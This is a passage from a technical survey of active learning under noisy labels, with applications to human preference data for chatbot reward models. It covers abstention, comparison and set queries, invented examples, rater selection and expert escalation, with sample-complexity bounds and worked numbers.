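labels, where $\theta_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is the disagreement coefficient. For length thresholds the coefficient is 2, so the number of labels grows only as $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$. Even with the largest possible coefficient it grows as $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, and not as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The theorem also covers misspecification. In the example with a million unrelated preferences, the rule "the longer answer is better" is wrong on 49% of the prompts. If each refusal counts as 0.49 of an error, declining on every prompt does as well as the rule and needs no labels. If raters instead err independently on a quarter of all answers, declining would be much worse than predicting, and Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that their algorithm rarely declines in that case.

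The factor $1/p^2$ means this takes many questions at moderate accuracy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the coefficient, the factor is smaller than the usual noise term $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\nu p$. With 10% noise, that means an excess error below 0.001 at a price of 0.49, or below 0.01 at a price of 0.4.

The comparison also favors the learner, because the learner may decline and the rule it competes with may not. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* points out that the gain disappears if both may decline. The learner must then determine whether the probability of the less likely label is just above or just below $1/2-p$, since that decides whether declining is better than predicting. This is another coin problem, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Declining therefore helps a developer who only needs to match the best rule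 that always predicts, but it doesn't make it easier to learn exactly when to decline.

### A version that can run

Like A², Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm has to keep track of every rule it has not yet eliminated. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* replaces this with least-squares regression, which is fast for many classes of functions. Each function predicts the probability of the label $+1$, and the learner considers all the functions that fit the labels so far almost as well as the best one. For any example, these functions give a range of probabilities.

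Suppose $p = 0.05$. If the range is 52% to 70%, the learner predicts $+1$ without asking. If it is 47% to 54%, the learner declines without asking, because the true probability is within 5 points of an even split. It asks for a label only if the range includes 50% and also extends below 45% or above 55%, such as 40% to 60%.

The number of labels again grows only with a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For linear functions with $d$ features, the guarantee holds for every distribution of examples. However, the bound is of order $d^2/p^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 4 million for $d = 100$ and $p = 0.05$. The main result also assumes that the true probabilities are in the learner's class, though an extension allows some misspecification.

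This learner declines only on examples that are close to an even split. If it later has to guess on them, the expected error of each guess is at most $p$ higher than that of the best prediction. It also doesn't get stuck on exact ties, unlike a learner that keeps asking until it determines which label is more likely. For any sufficiently large budget of $B$ labels, there is a problem on which that second learner wastes so many labels that its excess error is still of order $1/B$.

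### Near-ties in a reward model

A developer can treat a comparison between two answers as undecided if a reward model's scores for them differ by less than some margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $p = 0.05$ corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. When choosing the best of eight answers, the developer could pick any answer within 0.2 of the top score, or show the leading ones to a person.

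The margin lets the learner stop once it knows a pair is close, but finding that out also takes labels. If raters are evenly split, it takes about 400 answers to establish with 95% confidence that the true split is between 45% and 55%. A learner that shares information between pairs may need far fewer answers per pair.

Leaving near-ties undecided doesn't correct biases that most raters share. If 73% of raters choose a confident but wrong answer, the pair doesn't look like a near-tie, so the learner would not leave it undecided.

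### Letting raters answer "no preference"

Giving raters a third option, "no preference", changes the labels but not the learner's output. Suppose a rater perceives the difference in reward with a random error that follows the logistic curve, and answers "no preference" when the perceived difference is smaller than some cutoff. For a near-tie, this answer gives almost no evidence about which version is better, because it is almost equally likely whichever one is better. But when raters do choose a version, their choices are more reliable.

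If raters use the option on a third of near-ties, a pair that would otherwise split 55 to 45 takes about 230 answers to settle with 95% confidence, instead of 270. If they use it on 80% of near-ties, it takes about 420. In both cases, halving the difference in reward quadruples the number of answers needed, as it does without the option.

A "no preference" answer is also weak evidence of how close a pair is. If the cutoff is set so that raters give this answer on 33% of exact ties, they also give it on 27% of pairs with a reward difference of 1 and on 7% of pairs with a difference of 3. The learner would need many such answers to identify a near-tie, and it would have to allow for some raters calling ties much more often than others, as happened in the study of aesthetic judgement.

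### Comparing two examples

In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) studied a learner that can ask two kinds of question. For example, to learn which restaurants a person likes, it can ask whether they liked a particular one or which of two they liked more.

Suppose each restaurant is a point in the plane, and a straight line separates those the person likes from the others. In each round the learner asks for the labels of 30 random points, then uses up to 30 comparisons to find which liked point and which disliked point are closest to the line. The closest liked point is a corner of the outline around the liked points in the sample. Moving from this corner towards either neighbouring corner never brings us nearer to the line, so the person must also like every restaurant in the wedge between these two directions. The same argument works for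 the disliked points.

At least half the time, a round settles half of the remaining points, so a million points take at most about 2,400 questions on average. If the learner can ask only for labels, it may have to ask about nearly all of the million points.

In three dimensions, comparisons no longer give an exponential saving in the worst case. Kane and colleagues constructed $n$ points and $n+1$ ways of dividing them that all put the points in the same order, so comparing points does not help distinguish the divisions. The exponential saving returns if every point is at least some minimum distance from the boundary, or if the points' coordinates have few digits. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that weak conditions on the distribution of the examples are also enough.

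All of this assumes perfect answers. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, allow errors in both kinds of answer, as long as every flip rate is at most $1/2-\lambda$. They also assume errors are persistent. Their learner therefore sorts a sample using Braverman and Mossel's method, which puts every item near its true place. It then relies only on comparisons between items far apart in the sorted list.

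For a wide range of distributions and any number of features, the number of questions grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. But the bound also contains the factor $1/\lambda^{10}$, which is about 48,000 at a flip rate of 16% and ten billion at 40%. A better analysis might reduce this factor, but the current guarantee is of little practical use for raters as noisy as those who compare chatbot answers.

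Under Tsybakov noise, the exponential saving disappears again. For $\kappa = 2$, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions, even in the plane. They see reliability as the main advantage of comparisons in this case. Their learner outputs "I don't know" on a small share of examples and, with high probability, makes no mistakes on the rest.

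### Replacing expensive labels with cheap comparisons

Comparisons can also save money without reducing the total number of questions, if they cost less than labels. A precise assessment of a patient's health may require surgery, for example, while a doctor may easily see which of two patients is healthier. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, use comparisons to sort the examples, then use labels to find the point in the sorted list where the label changes. Because labels are needed only to find that point, their number hardly depends on how rich the hypothesis class is.

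The number of comparisons depends on the dimension $d$. Xu and colleagues prove that the total number of labels and comparisons must be at least on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and larger under Tsybakov noise. Most of these queries are comparisons, which are easier for raters to give than labels.

The comparisons have to be very accurate. Suppose they rank a group of healthy patients, 10% of the total, just below an equally large group of ill patients. Only 2% of randomly chosen comparisons are then wrong, but every cutoff misclassifies at least 10% of patients. In general, if a share $\nu'$ of comparisons is wrong, the error rate can be as high as $\sqrt{\nu'}$ when labels serve only to place the cutoff. To get the error rate below 5%, the learner needs at most 0.25% of comparisons to be wrong.

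For chatbots, how useful this is depends on what the developer wants to know. If the goal is to sort single answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones, ordinary preference judgements can serve as the cheap comparisons. But if the goal is to predict preferences, each label already compares two answers, so the additional question would have to compare two pairs. It would ask whether A is better than B by more than C is better than D. Raters may find this hard, since the strength of a preference carried little information in the HelpSteer3 audit.

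### Questions about many examples at once

A rater can often find one example of a certain kind on a screen much faster than they can label everything on it. Balcan and Hanneke (2011), in *Robust Interactive Learning*, study a learner that shows the rater a set of examples. The rater points to one with the requested label, such as a picture of a house among a hundred thumbnails, or says that there are none.

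If the rater makes no errors, this solves the problem of the narrow band of acceptable lengths. Instead of trying about 500 slots one by one, the learner shows an answer from every slot and asks the rater to pick an acceptable one. More generally, the learner can predict each label by a majority vote of the remaining rules and ask the rater to point out a mistake. Each mistake the rater finds eliminates at least half of those rules.

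Noise takes away much of this advantage. If the rater misjudges 10% of the answers, about 100 of the 1,000 slots will wrongly look acceptable, and the rater may point to any of them. Balcan and Hanneke found that, under bounded noise, asking about sets multiplies the number of queries needed by about the largest flip rate. If that rate is 10%, the learner needs roughly a tenth as many queries as with ordinary labels.

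Under arbitrary noise with a rate $\nu$ below 1/32, the learner still needs on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries, up to logarithms. The proof uses the same uncertain examples as Beygelzimer and colleagues. When raters are almost evenly split on every example in a set, nearly half of the examples have whichever label the learner asks for. The learner could therefore find such an example by requesting labels for randomly chosen members of the set. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes at most 2.4 labels on average, so a question about a whole set replaces no more than two or three ordinary label requests.

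Balcan and Hanneke's algorithm reaches the bound in two stages. It first finds a rule with an error rate within a constant factor of $\nu$. It then takes a pool of about $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$ examples, as many as a passive learner would need, and asks the rater to correct all of the rule's mistakes. The rule is wrong on only a share of order $\nu$ of these examples, so the rater makes about $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ corrections.

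In 2011, for many classes, this was fewer queries than anyone could guarantee with ordinary labels. Hanneke's 2025 theorem gives ordinary labels the same leading term, so the remaining advantage of questions about sets is in the lower-order terms. For $d = 100$ and a noise rate of 3%, the rough formulas give about 10,900 ordinary labels or 1,400 questions about sets at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ they give about 190,000 labels or 91,000 questions, so the saving shrinks from about eightfold to about twofold.

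Such questions can also burden the rater, who may have to look at the learner's entire dataset. Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024), in *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, limit the learner to yes-or-no questions about simple regions, such as whether all answers between 200 and 300 words are acceptable. For points in the plane, two lines can divide any set into four parts with about a quarter of the points each. The unknown boundary is a straight line and crosses each of the two lines at most once, so it misses at least one part. The learner can find that part with eight questions, then repeat this with the remaining points.

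For any class of VC dimension $d$, Kontonis and colleagues prove that on the order of $d\log n$ such questions label $n$ examples perfectly, using regions only a few times as complex as the rules. They assume perfect answers, and this kind of question is particularly sensitive to errors because a single mistake can turn a "yes" into a "no". If a rater judges 20 answers one at a time, with a 16% chance of getting each wrong, the chance that all 20 judgements are right is only 3%.

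### Invented examples

A learner can also make up examples that are not in its pool. Wang and Dughmi explain that this makes straight lines in the plane easy to learn, because the learner can ask about points away from the circle in Dasgupta's construction and search for the line directly. Intervals stay hard to learn, since a narrow interval can still be anywhere.

People may not be able to answer such questions. Kane and colleagues cite Baum and Lang's 1992 experiments as evidence that a learner with too rich a choice of queries can do badly in practice. Wang and Dughmi cite the same work for the concern that invented inputs can be unnatural or hard to interpret. This may be less of a problem for text, because a language model can write two fluent versions of an answer that differ only in length. But if the learner invents a pair close to the boundary, the rater still has to choose between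 two nearly tied answers.

*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) compares choosing examples from a pool with inventing them, for linear classifiers with normally distributed examples. A small share $q$ of the examples has the rarer label. Up to logarithmic factors, an active learner with a pool of realistic size needs about $d/q$ labels, hardly fewer than a passive learner, while a learner that invents examples needs only about $1/q+d$, even under arbitrary noise.

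With perfect labels, the learner could do even better by asking about examples so extreme that one of them must have the rarer label. Such examples almost never occur in the data, so a tiny noise rate is enough to make all of their labels wrong. The guarantee under noise is also weaker than the one in the earlier lower bounds, because it only limits the learner's error rate to a constant multiple of the best rule's, plus $\varepsilon$. If the best rule errs 10% of the time, the learner may err two or three times as often, however many questions it asks.

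### Choosing the rater

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* chooses a rater along with each pair. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability $b$ that depends on the rater and on the topic:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The rater guesses at $b = 0$ and picks the better answer more often as $b$ increases. The learner uses the D-optimal rule to select the pair and rater that add the most information about the reward's weights. The information from a comparison is proportional to $b^2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the rater picks the better answer.

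| Reliability $b$ | Correct at a difference of 0.2 | Information | Correct at a difference of 3 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.06 | 82% | 0.037 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.25 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.96 | 99.8% | 0.010 |

When two answers are nearly tied, the most reliable rater is by far the most informative. The paper proves that a less reliable rater can be more informative when one answer is clearly better, because a rater who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. At a difference of 3, the most informative rater has $b = 0.8$ and is right 92% of the time.

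The paper concludes that a developer should not rely only on lawyers for legal questions. But all raters in this model share the same reward, so a less reliable rater contributes useful randomness rather than a different point of view. If the learner only needs to know which answer is better, the most reliable rater is always the best choice.

With enough labels, the volume of the confidence region for the weights is guaranteed to become as small as any choice of pairs and raters can make it. The loss from acting on the estimated reward shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing this loss to $\varepsilon$ therefore still takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, so the choice of raters improves the constant but not the rate.

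In a simulation with 20 raters and 1,000 labels, the average error of the estimated weights was 1.25 when the learner chose both pairs and raters. It was 1.48 when it chose only pairs, 2.16 when it chose only raters, and 3.30 when it chose neither.

The gains on recorded human preferences were smaller. The experiment used about 42,000 comparisons from PRISM, with raters divided into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and a budget of 5,000 labels. For each question, the trained reward models then chose one of two to four answers that people had scored out of 100. Selecting both pairs and raters gave an average score of about 69.7 for the chosen answers, compared with 68.7 for random selection. In a second run with larger batches, the advantage was 0.5 points. Selecting pairs alone did slightly worse than random selection in both runs.

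The reliabilities in this experiment are estimated from preference data. To make them identifiable, the method assumes that all groups are equally reliable on one of the topics. It also can't distinguish careless raters from raters with different tastes, because both disagree with the common reward. A learner that avoids "unreliable" groups may therefore ignore a minority's preferences.

The five alternatives in these experiments did not include a majority vote on repeated questions, but the model allows a rough comparison for near-ties. In the simulation, reliabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the best of 20 raters has a reliability of about 1.9. One answer from this rater is worth about 3.6 answers from randomly chosen raters in a simple majority vote, or 2.7 if the learner weights each vote by the rater's reliability. If the best rater charges four times as much as the others,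 it is better for the developer to put the question to several randomly chosen raters.

### A few reliable raters among many cheap ones

A developer can also have ordinary raters judge every pair and pay experts only for the disputed ones. Suppose three ordinary raters judge each pair, each with an independent flip rate of 16%, and an expert with a flip rate of 5% decides whenever the three disagree. The expert sees 40% of the pairs, and the final label is wrong 2.4% of the time.

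Repeating the question to ordinary raters can be more accurate than the mixed scheme. If the learner keeps asking until one answer leads by three votes, it needs 4.4 answers per pair on average and is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Once an expert's answer costs four times as much as an ordinary one, the mixed scheme is also more expensive, costing as much as 4.6 ordinary answers per pair.

The calculation changes if raters are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest. Three raters again disagree on about 40% of pairs, but now all of these are near-ties. The expert will probably find them hard too, and settling them improves the learner's accuracy very little. Repeating the question is no better, because it takes many votes to produce a lead.

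Experts are more useful when ordinary raters share a mistake, but experts who see only disputed pairs will miss many of those mistakes. If 73% of raters prefer the confident wrong answer, all three raters of a pair will choose it 39% of the time, and the expert will never see those pairs. To catch such mistakes, the developer has to send experts some pairs on which the raters agreed.
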